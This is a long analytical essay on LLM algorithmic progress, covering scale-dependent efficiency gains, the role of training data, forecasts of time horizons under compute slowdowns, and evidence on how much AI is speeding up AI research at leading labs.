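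The Chinchilla study brought another gain that depends on scale. Before 2022, the best-known advice, from Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI, was to spend most additional compute on larger models. A developer with a hundred times more compute would make the model about 29 times larger and use only 3.5 times more text. The Chinchilla rule increases both about tenfold. Following the Kaplan rule made little difference in small runs but wasted a lot of compute in large ones. Gundlach and his co-authors calculated this gain rather than measuring it, and they had to assume that developers followed the Kaplan rule. For many models, nobody knows whether they did.

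The table below extends the reconstruction to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical compute budget for notable models in 2023. The last column uses logarithms because the factors multiply.

| Source of the gain since 2012 | Factor | Share of the logarithmic gain |
|---|---|---|
| LSTMs to early Transformers | 352x | 72% |
| Chinchilla rebalancing | 3.7x | 16% |
| Sparse models and all tested components | 2.6x | 12% |
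| Total | 3,360x | 100% |

Scale-dependent changes thus make up 88% of the reconstructed gain. The reconstructed total is 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000-fold gain it was meant to explain. Better data, better tokenization, many small inventions or errors in the fitted curves could account for the rest. The two totals are closer as annual rates over the eleven years, at 2.1 times a year for the reconstructed gain and 2.5 for the full gain.

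Developers with small budgets saw much less of this progress. At 10^16 FLOP, the team estimates a total gain of perhaps 20-fold, compared with 32-fold from ten years of Moore's law. Erdil and Besiroglu found slower gains at low accuracy, which fits this pattern, although their estimates at high accuracy are noisy.

### A rate that depends on the reference

If efficiency gains depend on scale, the rate of algorithmic progress is defined only relative to a chosen older algorithm. Suppose a developer trains the same kind of sparse Transformer every year and changes only the compute, which grows 4.1-fold a year. Gundlach and his co-authors calculate that its efficiency relative to an LSTM rises about 63% a year. It stays about twice as efficient as a dense Transformer. For illustration, the table starts from a 1,000-fold advantage over the LSTM.

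| Year | Training compute | Efficiency relative to an LSTM | Relative to a dense Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1x | 1,000x | 2x |
| 1 | 4.1x | 1,630x | 2x |
| 2 | 17x | 2,660x | 2x |
| 3 | 69x | 4,330x | 2x |

Nobody invented anything in these three years, but the third column still shows exponential progress because an LSTM would have needed more and more compute to keep up. Nobody would build that LSTM, so the growing ratio has little practical meaning.

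This is a problem for forecasts that multiply compute growth by an efficiency trend. If part of the measured efficiency trend comes from compute growth, the product is still right for the past, when both grew together, but it is a poor guide to a future in which only one of them grows.

### Extrapolating from small models

The largest networks in these experiments had 29 million parameters, and the final runs took three days on eight chips. According to the fitted curves, the Transformer needed roughly 3 × 10^16 FLOP to reach the loss at which its advantage was 29-fold. The 2023 budget is about 400,000 times larger. The experiments therefore measured a factor of 29, and the increase from 29 to 352 comes from extrapolating two fitted lines over more than five orders of magnitude of compute.

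Small errors in the slopes cause large errors in the total gain over that distance. When the team changed the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, with the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP held fixed, the total gain ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. When they changed the exponent without fixing the curve to a measured point, it ranged from 17-fold to 2.16 million-fold. Scale-dependent changes still accounted for the largest share of the gain in these tests, so the experiments support that explanation much better than they support any particular total. An earlier version of the paper put the total above 20,000-fold at 10^23 FLOP, according to Epoch AI, and part of the difference between versions comes from extending the lines further.

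The LSTM may also have been at a disadvantage because researchers have spent years tuning large Transformers, and hardly anyone has done the same for LSTMs. Better LSTM settings could narrow the gap or change its slope. The study also stops in 2023, before most reasoning training took place.

### Better data instead of better algorithms

In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), the researcher Beren Millidge argues that forecasters call everything except compute "algorithmic" and so miss the importance of better training data. His main example is Qwen3, which he describes as almost identical to Llama 2 in architecture and training setup, yet vastly better. He credits the improvement almost entirely to larger datasets that match the tasks people care about. Llama 2 was trained mostly on random web pages, while Qwen3 was also trained on huge amounts of synthetic mathematics, code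 and multiple-choice questions.

Millidge also points to AI companies' spending on training data. Scale AI and Surge AI, which sell it, each had revenue of around $1 billion. Developers also pay doctors and other experts to write questions and worked answers, and they build copies of popular websites where agents can practise.

On this view, some of the efficiency gain applies to a narrower range of tasks than it seems to. Millidge compares the models to a child whose parents have prepared it for one exam since birth. The child will beat an equally able but unprepared one on that exam, but the result is weaker evidence of what either could do elsewhere. If developers choose training data to suit the benchmarks, efficiency on the benchmarks rises faster than efficiency in general.

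Millidge presented no detailed evidence and called his case "theoretically just vibes". He proposed training old and new designs on old and new data with the same compute to see which change helps more. Patel and Han (2026) ran a very similar experiment in *pretraining progress is mostly data*. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one published training recipe and one public collection of text. They then trained small models on different combinations and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks, since they could not compare losses, which depend on the text.

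| Change from 2019 to 2025, at 10^19 FLOP | Total gain | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Newer data | 12x | 1.51x |
| Newer model recipe | 3.7x | 1.24x |
| Both together | about 15x | 1.57x |

Data mattered more than recipes, as Millidge had predicted. The combined gain was smaller than the product of the separate gains (12 × 3.7 = 44), so the two overlap, as the components did in the ablations. A gain of 1.57 times a year is far below most of the estimates above.

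The result also depends on the test. Models trained on the Pile, a collection that includes computer code, scientific papers and patents, did worse than those trained on the older web text used for 2019, probably because the benchmarks consist mainly of general questions in English. The Pile models might have done better on a programming test.

Size is a further problem, because the largest known training run used about 50 million times more compute. Patel and Han suspect that careful filtering helps small models most, because small models have little capacity to waste on poor text. Large models need far more text and can tolerate lower quality. Better recipes may matter more at that scale, because many of them were designed to prevent failures that occur in large runs but not in small ones. An older study of web text supports some caution about the gains from data. Gundlach and his co-authors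 report that it found a tenfold gain for its own new dataset at 10^20 to 10^22 FLOP, but that most earlier datasets were within a factor of three of one another.

The data explanation also fits some estimates better than others. Training on data that resembles a benchmark raises scores on that benchmark. The 2024 study measured how well models predict standard texts, and training on synthetic exam questions should help much less with that. The study states that its estimate combines gains from better algorithms and better data, but it does not separate the two. Ho's 2025 paper excluded models known to rely on distillation and still found fast gains, although companies often don't disclose how they made their data.

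### Steven Byrnes's accounting

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes combines the two explanations and divides the improvements into five kinds.

| Kind of improvement | Examples | His estimate |
|---|---|---|
| The learning algorithm itself | Optimizers, sparse models | Under 10x since 2018, apart from the Transformer and its proper tuning |
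| Longer inputs | Ways to use less memory for long texts | Important, but hard to quantify |
| Fitting software to hardware | Faster chip code, less precise numbers | Useful up to a ceiling |
| Data | Expert examples, distillation | Large, but hard to quantify |
| New kinds of ability | Reasoning training, images, tools | Not really a matter of efficiency |

Under 10x in about eight years is at most 1.3 times a year, close to what Patel and Han later measured for model recipes.

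As a check, Byrnes looked at nanochat, a small open project by OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy that trains a model to match GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks for $73. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, so the price fell 600-fold in seven years. Byrnes suggests that 6x came from cheaper hardware, 5x from learning algorithms, 2.5x from fitting software to hardware and 8x from data. Excluding cheaper hardware, the gain is 100-fold, or 1.9x a year. He chose the four factors so that they would multiply to 600, so they show only that his account is possible.

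Byrnes also doubts Dario Amodei's 2025 guess of about a 4-fold gain a year, which would compound to 16,000-fold if it held for seven years. He suspects that AI companies count some gains twice. Suppose a company buys more chips and its utilisation falls from 60% to 40% because the larger system is harder to run. If its engineers bring utilisation back to 60%, they might record a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain. But anyone who had already counted the new chips at 60% utilisation would be counting that gain twice. Amodei's guess was for the rate in 2025, though, and he thought the rate had been much lower in 2020.

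Readers raised several objections. One reader listed more than a dozen techniques in recent models from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI that Gundlach and his co-authors had not tested, including an optimizer said to give a twofold gain by itself. A co-author of the study replied that the techniques came after the period the study covers. Byrnes revised his post in response to such comments, adding some of the techniques and raising his own estimate from 3–5x to 10x.

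Another reader thought reasoning training belongs in the efficiency total, because it lets a small model match a larger one that lacks it. The reader also questioned the distinction between data and algorithms. AlphaGo Zero learned from games against itself, so its data came from its algorithm. Much synthetic data also comes from algorithms, and a company that invents a better way to generate it has improved both its data and its algorithms.

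In a third objection, a reader defended the 2024 study against the claim that its trend is an artefact of scaling. The study's data include models from different years with similar compute. If the later ones were no better, the statistical model should in principle have shown no algorithmic progress. But the reader conceded that date and compute rise together so closely in the data that the result is very noisy.

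### Whether the gains can run out

If most of the measured gain comes from scale-dependent changes, it can continue without new ideas while training compute grows, but it fades when that growth stops. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes an extreme version, in which better algorithms raise capability only up to a limit set by the available compute. A new design that scales better than the Transformer would start another period of gains. But Gundlach and colleagues found only one such architecture change in eleven years, so nobody can say when to expect the next. It might also look unremarkable in small experiments, so a research programme short of compute could miss it.

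Improvements that work at every scale don't have this weakness, but they have been small. At 1.3 times a year, they would take almost nine years to give a tenfold gain. Some other gains can be made only once, such as correcting a bad balance between model size and data. Large training runs reached between 38% and 55% of their chips' rated speed in 2024 and 2025, according to figures that one of Byrnes's readers collected, so using the chips more fully could speed up training by at most a factor of about 2.6.

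If data explains most of the gain, the outlook depends on the kind of data. Most of the collections Patel and Han tested were selected from the same archive of web pages, and better filtering of a fixed archive must eventually produce smaller gains. Distillation can keep improving small models only while the larger models they imitate improve. Expert examples and practice tasks have no such limit, but they cost money to produce. Millidge thinks covering every human skill this way would be extremely slow and expensive. Forethought is more optimistic in *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), and expects data shortages to slow an AI-driven acceleration but not stop it.

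Recent progress somewhat supports the data explanation. In early 2026, Epoch AI noted that capabilities had improved over the previous year although training compute had grown little. Scale-dependent gains cannot easily explain this because they require larger training runs, whereas better data can improve a model of the same size. But over a single year, the one-time move to reasoning training could also explain much of the improvement.

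## What slower compute growth would do to progress

If hardware growth slowed, algorithmic progress might continue at the same pace or slow down too. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) model the second case in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They assume that researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, so slower growth in compute also slows growth in algorithmic efficiency. Their main result is that halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of METR's time horizon.

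### The derivation

The model starts from effective compute. If Y is the time horizon, A is algorithmic efficiency and C is training compute, then Y depends on A × C. Suppose this relation is a power law, Y ∝ (A × C)^γ, where γ (gamma) measures how much a larger training run lengthens the horizon. Growth rates of multiplied quantities add, so

growth rate of Y = γ × (growth rate of C + growth rate of A)

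For algorithms, the model uses the research equation from the debate about a software explosion, but with experimental compute, E, as the only research input:

growth rate of A ∝ E^λ × A^(-β)

As before, steady progress requires λ times the growth rate of E to equal β times the growth rate of A, so

growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of E

Finally, the model assumes that developers split their research compute between experiments and training runs in constant proportions. C and E then both grow at the same rate, g, and

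growth rate of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × g

Everything in front of g is constant, so the time horizon's growth rate rises and falls in proportion to g.

For example, suppose compute and time horizons both double every 7 months, which is 3.3-fold growth a year. If the growth rate of compute halved, both would double every 14 months, or grow 1.8-fold a year. Over three years, horizons would grow 6-fold instead of 35-fold.

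The slowdown delays distant milestones most. The table assumes that the time horizon is now two hours and that compute growth halves two years from now.

| Time horizon | Time to reach it at the old pace | With the slowdown | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working day (8 hours) | 1.2 years | 1.2 years | none |
| Working week (40 hours) | 2.5 years | 3.0 years | 0.5 years |
| Working month (167 hours) | 3.7 years | 5.4 years | 1.7 years |
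| Working year (2,000 hours) | 5.8 years | 9.6 years | 3.8 years |

Requiring higher reliability has the same effect as requiring a longer task. A model's 80% horizon is shorter than its 50% horizon, so more of the growth needed to reach a given task length would come after compute growth slows.

### The evidence for the power law

Whitfill and colleagues checked the first step with two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within each family differ in size but share their algorithms, so differences in their horizons should come from compute. The researchers estimated most of the horizons from benchmark scores. Plotted against compute on logarithmic axes, the horizons lay close to straight lines with similar slopes, and a single slope explained 91% of the variation within families. This rose to 95% after they corrected for an inefficient balance between model size and data.

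The estimated γ is 0.454, so ten times more training compute makes the horizon 2.8 times longer. At that rate, for the horizon to double every 7 months, effective compute has to grow almost 14-fold a year. Training compute supplied roughly a factor of 4 of that growth, which leaves a factor of about 3.5 for algorithms and data, with a 95% interval of about 2 to 37.

The lines flattened slightly at the top. When the researchers allowed for this in the forecast, the delay in reaching a one-week horizon grew from two years to seven. Data from two model families isn't enough to tell which version of the forecast is right. It also can't be used to test whether experiments drive efficiency, because the algorithms within each family stay the same, so that claim rests mainly on theory. Staff numbers and spending on data also grew exponentially over the same years, and either could have produced a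 similar straight line.

### The forecast and its dates

The researchers estimated future compute from OpenAI's spending projections to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025. They assumed that the computing power a dollar buys would keep growing at its 2018–2025 rate. On this path, OpenAI's compute follows its past trend until about 2028, and then its growth slows. A one-month horizon at 50% reliability arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, it arrives seven years later than on the old trend.

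Results from 2026 have made these dates obsolete. If horizons double every four months from Claude Mythos Preview's 16 hours in May 2026, they will reach a working month around the middle of 2027, before the projected slowdown begins. OpenAI's spending has also exceeded the earlier trend. The proportional rule could still hold for later milestones, but the faster growth since 2024 casts doubt on one of its assumptions, that horizons grow at a constant rate.

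### Adding researchers to the model

The equation for algorithms has no term for research labour, human or AI. It therefore assumes that no amount of AI labour can make up for missing compute, which rules out self-sustaining software progress. The researchers acknowledge this and say that their forecast applies only until such progress begins, if it ever does.

Including human staff makes little difference. If OpenAI's workforce kept growing 1.6-fold a year while compute growth halved, Whitfill and colleagues estimate that horizon growth would fall by about 45% instead of 50%. They think slower compute growth would probably come with slower hiring, because the same investment pays for both.

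AI researchers could matter more, because better algorithms let the same chips do more research. Suppose AI does all the labour, labour has a weight of one third in research and compute for experiments has two thirds. If the chips for both grow at rate g, the research equation gives

growth rate of A = r × g / (1 - r/3)

where r is λ/β, the returns to research. At r = 0.95, the value that Whitfill and colleagues use for OpenAI, efficiency grows at 1.4 times the rate of compute, compared with 0.95 times without AI researchers. Progress is faster, but halving g still halves it. The rule breaks down as r approaches 3, where the denominator reaches zero and software progress can sustain itself without more chips.

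A rough calculation in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* puts the current feedback below the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration, though it seems to be getting stronger. The paper also describes a second, financial feedback loop, in which better models earn more revenue, which pays for more compute. A slowdown could therefore also leave less money for compute.

### GPT-5 and the missing experiments

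Some developers have already made better models with less training compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that GPT-5's final training run was very likely smaller than GPT-4.5's, although GPT-5 was better at coding, search and many other tasks.

OpenAI had found that reasoning training was a more productive use of its compute. Until late 2024, most developers used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for later stages. Reasoning training then let developers match a model's performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining compute. In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer that would have spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on later stages could now get the same result with $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million on later stages. OpenAI could have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but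 this would have taken more experiments, training data and time, and rivals were already ahead in coding.

This is not a clean test, because compute for the final run (C in the model) fell while compute for experiments (E) rose. OpenAI's spending on research compute, which includes experiments, rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. If a dollar also bought 1.4 times as much computing power, research compute grew about 2.5-fold.

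Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than to final training runs or serving customers. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* reports that experiments use 90% of research compute and final runs use 10%, and cites similar ratios for Chinese companies. The size of a final run is therefore a poor measure of the total compute used to develop a model.

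The compute used in final training runs has grown surprisingly little. Epoch AI notes that most leading models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4, including o3, used less than three times its training compute. Yet METR's time horizon estimate rose from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 to 121 minutes for o3, which came out 25 months later. If the horizon grows as compute to the power γ = 0.454, tripling compute would lengthen it only 1.6-fold. Better algorithms and data would have to account for the rest, which means raising efficiency about 25-fold a year.

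That is far above the model's central estimate of 3.5, though within its wide interval. Growth in experimental compute can't easily explain it. If efficiency grows at 0.95 times the rate of compute on a logarithmic scale, experimental compute would have had to grow about 30-fold a year. More likely, reasoning training brought a large, one-time gain that the model's smooth equation does not capture.

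The comparison also leaves out training data. Developers publish almost nothing about what they spend on it, so nobody can say how much of GPT-5's improvement came from better examples and practice tasks.

### DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had a stronger reason to economise because US export controls limited its access to advanced chips. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek's V3 model took 2.788 million hours of chip time to train. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took about 11 times as much, 30.84 million hours, on better chips and performed about as well or worse.

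The comparison shows how much one developer can save compared with another, but not what happens when compute stops growing. Meta chose a dense model, while DeepSeek used a sparse one, less precise arithmetic, and a more compact form of attention, the mechanism by which Transformers relate each token to others. The companies also used different training data. Some observers doubt DeepSeek's figures, which in any case cover only the final run. The figures leave out DeepSeek's own experiments and the work of others who had developed sparse models on less restricted hardware.

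DeepSeek's chief executive said the company's main problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. V3 is therefore good evidence that a developer with limited hardware can come close to the frontier, but weak evidence that the frontier would keep advancing if every developer faced the same limit.

### Which innovations need more compute

*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025), a guest essay for Epoch AI based on the same research, distinguishes compute-independent innovations, which help both small and large models, from compute-dependent ones. How well the latter work depends on the model's scale, and they can even make small models worse.

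The research team classified innovations from the literature and tested some of them on small versions of GPT-2, the largest with about 165 million parameters. The table combines published gains with the team's own measurements.

| Innovation | Class | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Compute-dependent | 20–50x |
| Sparse models (mixture of experts) | Compute-dependent | about 7x |
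| Sparse attention, which compares each token with only some of the others | Compute-dependent | 4.8–7x |
| Multi-query attention, which saves memory | Compute-dependent | about 1x in training |
| Layer normalization, RoPE and FlashAttention together | Compute-independent | 3.5x |

The three innovations in the last row stabilise the numbers inside the network, encode word order and speed up attention on the chip. Their combined gain of 3.5 appeared even in the small test models. The compute-dependent innovations the team tested made the smallest models worse and had little net effect on the larger ones.

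Josephson attributes perhaps 99% of the total historical gain to compute-dependent innovations. That looks too high, because the figures in the table give about 85% on a logarithmic scale. Gundlach and colleagues attribute a similar share, 88%, to scale-dependent changes, but the agreement is partly a coincidence, because they treat sparse models as saving compute by about the same factor at every scale. The Chicago team classified sparse models mostly by how developers use them, not by tests at many sizes.

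Even if most past gains depended on compute, some similar gains would still be possible during a slowdown. The smaller of the original Transformers took 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP to train and matched a translation system that had taken 7.7 × 10^19. The largest known training run today used about 150 million times as much compute as that Transformer. A developer whose compute stopped growing could still find any innovation that helps at or below its present scale, but would miss those that start to help only in larger runs.

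Tom Davidson argues that researchers can also extrapolate from small experiments, and that progress has not slowed even though few organisations can afford runs near the frontier. Josephson replies that leading companies' "small" experiments now use dozens or hundreds of H100s, far more compute than most researchers had a few years ago. Both points are compatible with a gradual slowdown, in which researchers could run useful experiments on existing chips for years, but the experiments would stop getting larger.

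Researchers might also change what they look for. An appendix to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests they may have found so many algorithms suited to large runs because they expected runs to keep growing. With fixed compute, they would have more reason to look for methods that improve runs of the current size, as university researchers already do. Economists call this directed technical change. If they found such methods, a compute slowdown would hurt progress less than past gains from scale-dependent algorithms suggest.

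### The delay before a slowdown shows

Slower compute growth would take time to slow gains in AI capabilities. One reply to Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* estimates that if compute growth slows greatly by 2029, progress will become obviously slower only around 2031 or 2032. Developers need time to learn how to use the systems they have already bought, and to find enough data for them. Researchers who keep working with the same compute also run out of ideas only gradually. The reply gives a low-confidence guess that if companies stopped adding both compute and staff, algorithmic progress would take two or three years to fall to half its former rate.

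The research equation can turn this guess into a forecast. With all research inputs fixed, the growth rate of efficiency after t years is

g0 / (1 + β × g0 × t)

where g0 is the starting rate. If efficiency triples each year at first, a halving time of two to three years implies a β of about 0.3 to 0.46. The table uses 0.4 and leaves out any contribution from AI researchers.

| Years after inputs stop growing | Efficiency growth per year | Total gain | Total gain at the old rate |
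|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3x | – | – |
| 2 | 1.8x | 4.8x | 9x |
| 5 | 1.4x | 18x | 243x |
| 10 | 1.2x | 68x | about 59,000x |

Even without any new chips or staff, algorithms would still become 18 times more efficient in five years. But most of the gain forecasters would have expected from the old trend would be missing.

If compute growth only halved, the change would be harder to see. Whitfill and colleagues assume for simplicity that progress adjusts immediately. Without that assumption, but with the same β and their value for λ/β, a 7-month doubling time would rise to 9.4 months at once because training runs would grow more slowly. It would then rise to 11.4 months after two years and 12.8 after five, eventually approaching 14. Developers could hide even the initial rise for a while by moving compute from experiments to training. Raising the final run's share of compute from 10% to 20%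 would double its size and cut experiments by only a ninth, although fewer experiments would mean fewer new methods later.

Rapid progress in 2026 does not show that algorithms can advance without more hardware, because leading developers' total compute was still growing quickly that year, whatever happened to individual training runs. Rapid progress in 2030 would not show this either if compute growth slowed in 2029, because slower compute growth takes time to affect progress. But if capabilities were still improving at the old rate four or five years after a clear slowdown in research compute, the proportional model would be wrong.

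## How much AI already speeds up AI research

A compute slowdown would hurt AI progress less if AI could take over much of the research. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have published figures on how much of the research AI already does. Nearly all of these figures come from the companies' own records, and outsiders have few ways to check them.

### What the companies measure

The best-known figure is the share of code that AI writes. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. The Decoder reported the share as over 90%. Google says AI generates 50% of its new code.

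Anthropic has also had its own models rate how much of its AI research Claude "leads". By their ratings, the share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. People still supervise this work. Anthropic's chart shows AI leading or collaborating on more than 90% of research tasks but, as Naam points out, completing none autonomously.

In September, OpenAI said it had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern", by which it means a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and decide which results to pursue.

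| Measure | Figure | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Merged code at Anthropic that Claude wrote | over 80% (May 2026) | How useful the code is, and the time people spend checking it |
| New code at Google that AI generated | 50% (2026) | The same |
| Research at Anthropic that Claude "leads" | 26% (August 2026) | How much faster the work gets done |
| Running time of OpenAI's agents per human workday | 3.1 workdays (August 2026) | What the agents achieve in that time |
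| Successful 4–8 hour tasks at OpenAI that needed human help | over half (2026) | Tasks with an unclear outcome |

OpenAI's agents overtook its research staff in total working time only in June. By mid-August the median researcher was using over $600 of computation a day at OpenAI's public prices. In a chart described by Willison (2026), this figure stays around $150 into July and then climbs to $600 by late August. He guesses that it rose because staff had gained access to the model that became GPT-6 Astra. Although computation use rose about fourfold, research is unlikely to have sped up that much in the same few weeks.

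Some of OpenAI's other evidence is more convincing because it is about what people stopped doing. Several teams used to hold office hours to help researchers fix their experiments. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team has ended the sessions. The number of experiments per researcher was also higher in August than in any other month since records began in January 2025, although the company's computing power had grown too.

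AI agents still rely on people for longer tasks. In October, OpenAI's agents succeeded at 35% of tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. If more than half of those successes needed human help, the agents completed fewer than 18% of such tasks alone. High-level planning made up a tiny part of what the agents wrote.

### Why more code need not mean faster research

Speeding up one part of a job helps only until the other parts hold it up. Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law. If a share f of the work becomes s times faster, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

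1 / (1 - f + f/s)

If coding takes half of a researcher's time and becomes eight times faster, the whole job becomes only 1.8 times faster. Even instant coding would make the whole job only twice as fast. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic has run into this problem because Claude produces so much code that human review has become the constraint.

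Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, thinks the growth in code is still informative. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If each line is as good as before, all of Kwa's models imply that coding agents alone more than double a researcher's output. For example, suppose coding and other work matter equally and can partly replace each other, so that output is proportional to the square root of their product. Eight times the code with the same amount of other work then gives √8, or about 2.8, times the output.

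Others at METR disagree with Kwa, and the assumption about quality is doubtful. If coding took half of researchers' time and they could not use more code without also doing more of their other work, the amount of useful code could at most double. An eightfold rise therefore means that people can partly substitute code for other work, coding took far more than half of their time, or much of the new code adds little. As an example of the last possibility, a reader of Kwa's post said their team can test more product ideas than before but finds good ones about as often.

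An older survey also suggests that some of the extra work has low value. Anthropic studied 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025, and HotNews.ro's *O companie evaluată la 350 de miliarde de dolari* reports that 27% of their Claude-assisted work consisted of tasks nobody would otherwise have done. Such tasks can be useful, and a few may lead to discoveries, but people had not thought most of them worth their own time.

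METR (2026) asked people separately how much AI tools increased their speed and the value of their work. The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast, but the median increase in value was only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. Respondents put the increase in value at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and expected 2.5 times by March 2027. METR gives reasons to doubt the size of even these numbers.

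Agents also do best when somebody has already chosen the problem. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether an agent can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data, the success rate rose from about 20% in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later. Reproducing a paper is a useful research skill, but it doesn't involve deciding which question to ask or whether an unexpected answer is worth pursuing.

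### Anthropic's test for a doubling

Because activity is a poor guide to progress, Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for the pace of progress itself. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the two conditions. First, capabilities must be improving twice as fast as they did in their fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to the research, or Anthropic must expect them to. Second, AI must be a plausible cause of the increase, rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs.

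In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's private central estimate was just below 2, and that the company thought this more likely too high than too low but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold.

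METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before. METR had access to the scores of unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, and about 15 interviews with key staff. It is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started it in late 2025, but METR doubts that they can explain why it lasted. According to 80,000 Hours, METR's best guess is that about 80% of the present speed-up comes from AI.

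Readers have to take much of this on trust, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replies that many of METR's conclusions match his own. He defends the redactions, saying the details would show other developers how to go faster, but accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

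At the start of November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. 80,000 Hours reports that Anthropic said in a later filing that it had now crossed the threshold, given the current pace and what it expects from its next models. This replaces the August finding, but because the threshold counts expected progress, the filing does not show that a doubled pace has lasted for any particular period.

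### Objections to the estimate of two

Toby Ord accepts the scores, but when he treats the jump from Mythos's larger training run separately, he finds that the remaining trend is only about 1.4 times as fast as before. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replies that the scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part of its evidence that Anthropic allowed it to publish. That is a fair answer to the claim that METR relied on one chart, but it doesn't help outsiders choose between 1.4 and 2.

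The baseline may also be too low. METR lists reasons to think Anthropic progressed unusually slowly between 2023 and 2025, and the speed-up looks smaller when the company's models are compared with its rivals'. If the normal rate was 20% higher than Anthropic's early rate, a measured speed-up of 1.9 times would fall to 1.6. The index also favours tasks with clear answers, so it may overstate progress on other work. METR also names errors in the other direction, such as that some growth rates seem to have risen further in recent months and that the index has sometimes understated practical gains.

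The economist Karthik Tadepalli tested the comparison with rivals on public data, expecting to cast doubt on METR's result, but ended up convinced by it. Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, according to Mowshowitz, and now says he was seriously wrong.

Staff opinion is weaker evidence. In informal polls on Slack, people using Anthropic's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that this is double what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. In May, METR (2026) had criticised Anthropic for relying on a similar survey, citing the small sample, the framing of the questions and how hard it is for people to estimate such effects. Those problems apply just as much to the figure of 12.

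### How much faster researchers would have to work

A calculation by Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its assessment, makes the self-reports seem less extreme. She argues that researchers would have to work much more than twice as fast to double overall progress, because their work is only one of several inputs.

Suppose larger training runs and better algorithms each normally supply half of the growth in effective compute, on a logarithmic scale. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast for the total to double:

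0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2

If labour and experimental compute matter equally to algorithmic progress, tripling the pace of progress without more experimental compute takes 3², or 9, times as much effective labour. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 times faster algorithmic progress, which requires 4 to 9 times as much labour. If labour has a weight of only one third, as Ho and Whitfill assumed for their compute bottleneck, tripling the pace takes 3³, or 27, times as much labour.

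| Overall pace | Pace of algorithmic progress | Labour needed, weight 1/2 | Labour needed, weight 1/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3x | 1.6x | 2.6x | 4.1x |
| 1.4x | 1.8x | 3.2x | 5.8x |
| 2x | 3x | 9x | 27x |
| 3x | 5x | 25x | 125x |

If researchers were 12 times as productive, overall progress would be 2.2 times as fast with the higher weight for labour and 1.6 times as fast with the lower one. Staff reports and METR's estimate are therefore consistent, though each is too uncertain to confirm the other.

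Increasing labour here means something close to making researchers think faster. With a tenfold uplift, a researcher would get through ten days' work each day, which is more valuable than adding nine colleagues, because they would have to coordinate. The uplift also has to keep growing. Faster research uses up the easier discoveries sooner, while the human staff grows no faster than before, so AI has to contribute more each month to maintain the new pace. Cotra therefore thinks the uplift needed today may be about 10x, with a lot of uncertainty.

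### Whether the loop can sustain itself

A large speed-up does not by itself mean that progress will keep accelerating. Naam's estimate that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger implies, in a simple feedback model, that each unit of progress leads to only 0.1 to 0.2 units of further progress. The effects shrink at every round, and their total is

1 / (1 - 0.1) = 1.11 to 1 / (1 - 0.2) = 1.25

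times the original gain. At a strength of 1, every round would be as large as the last and the process would never die out.

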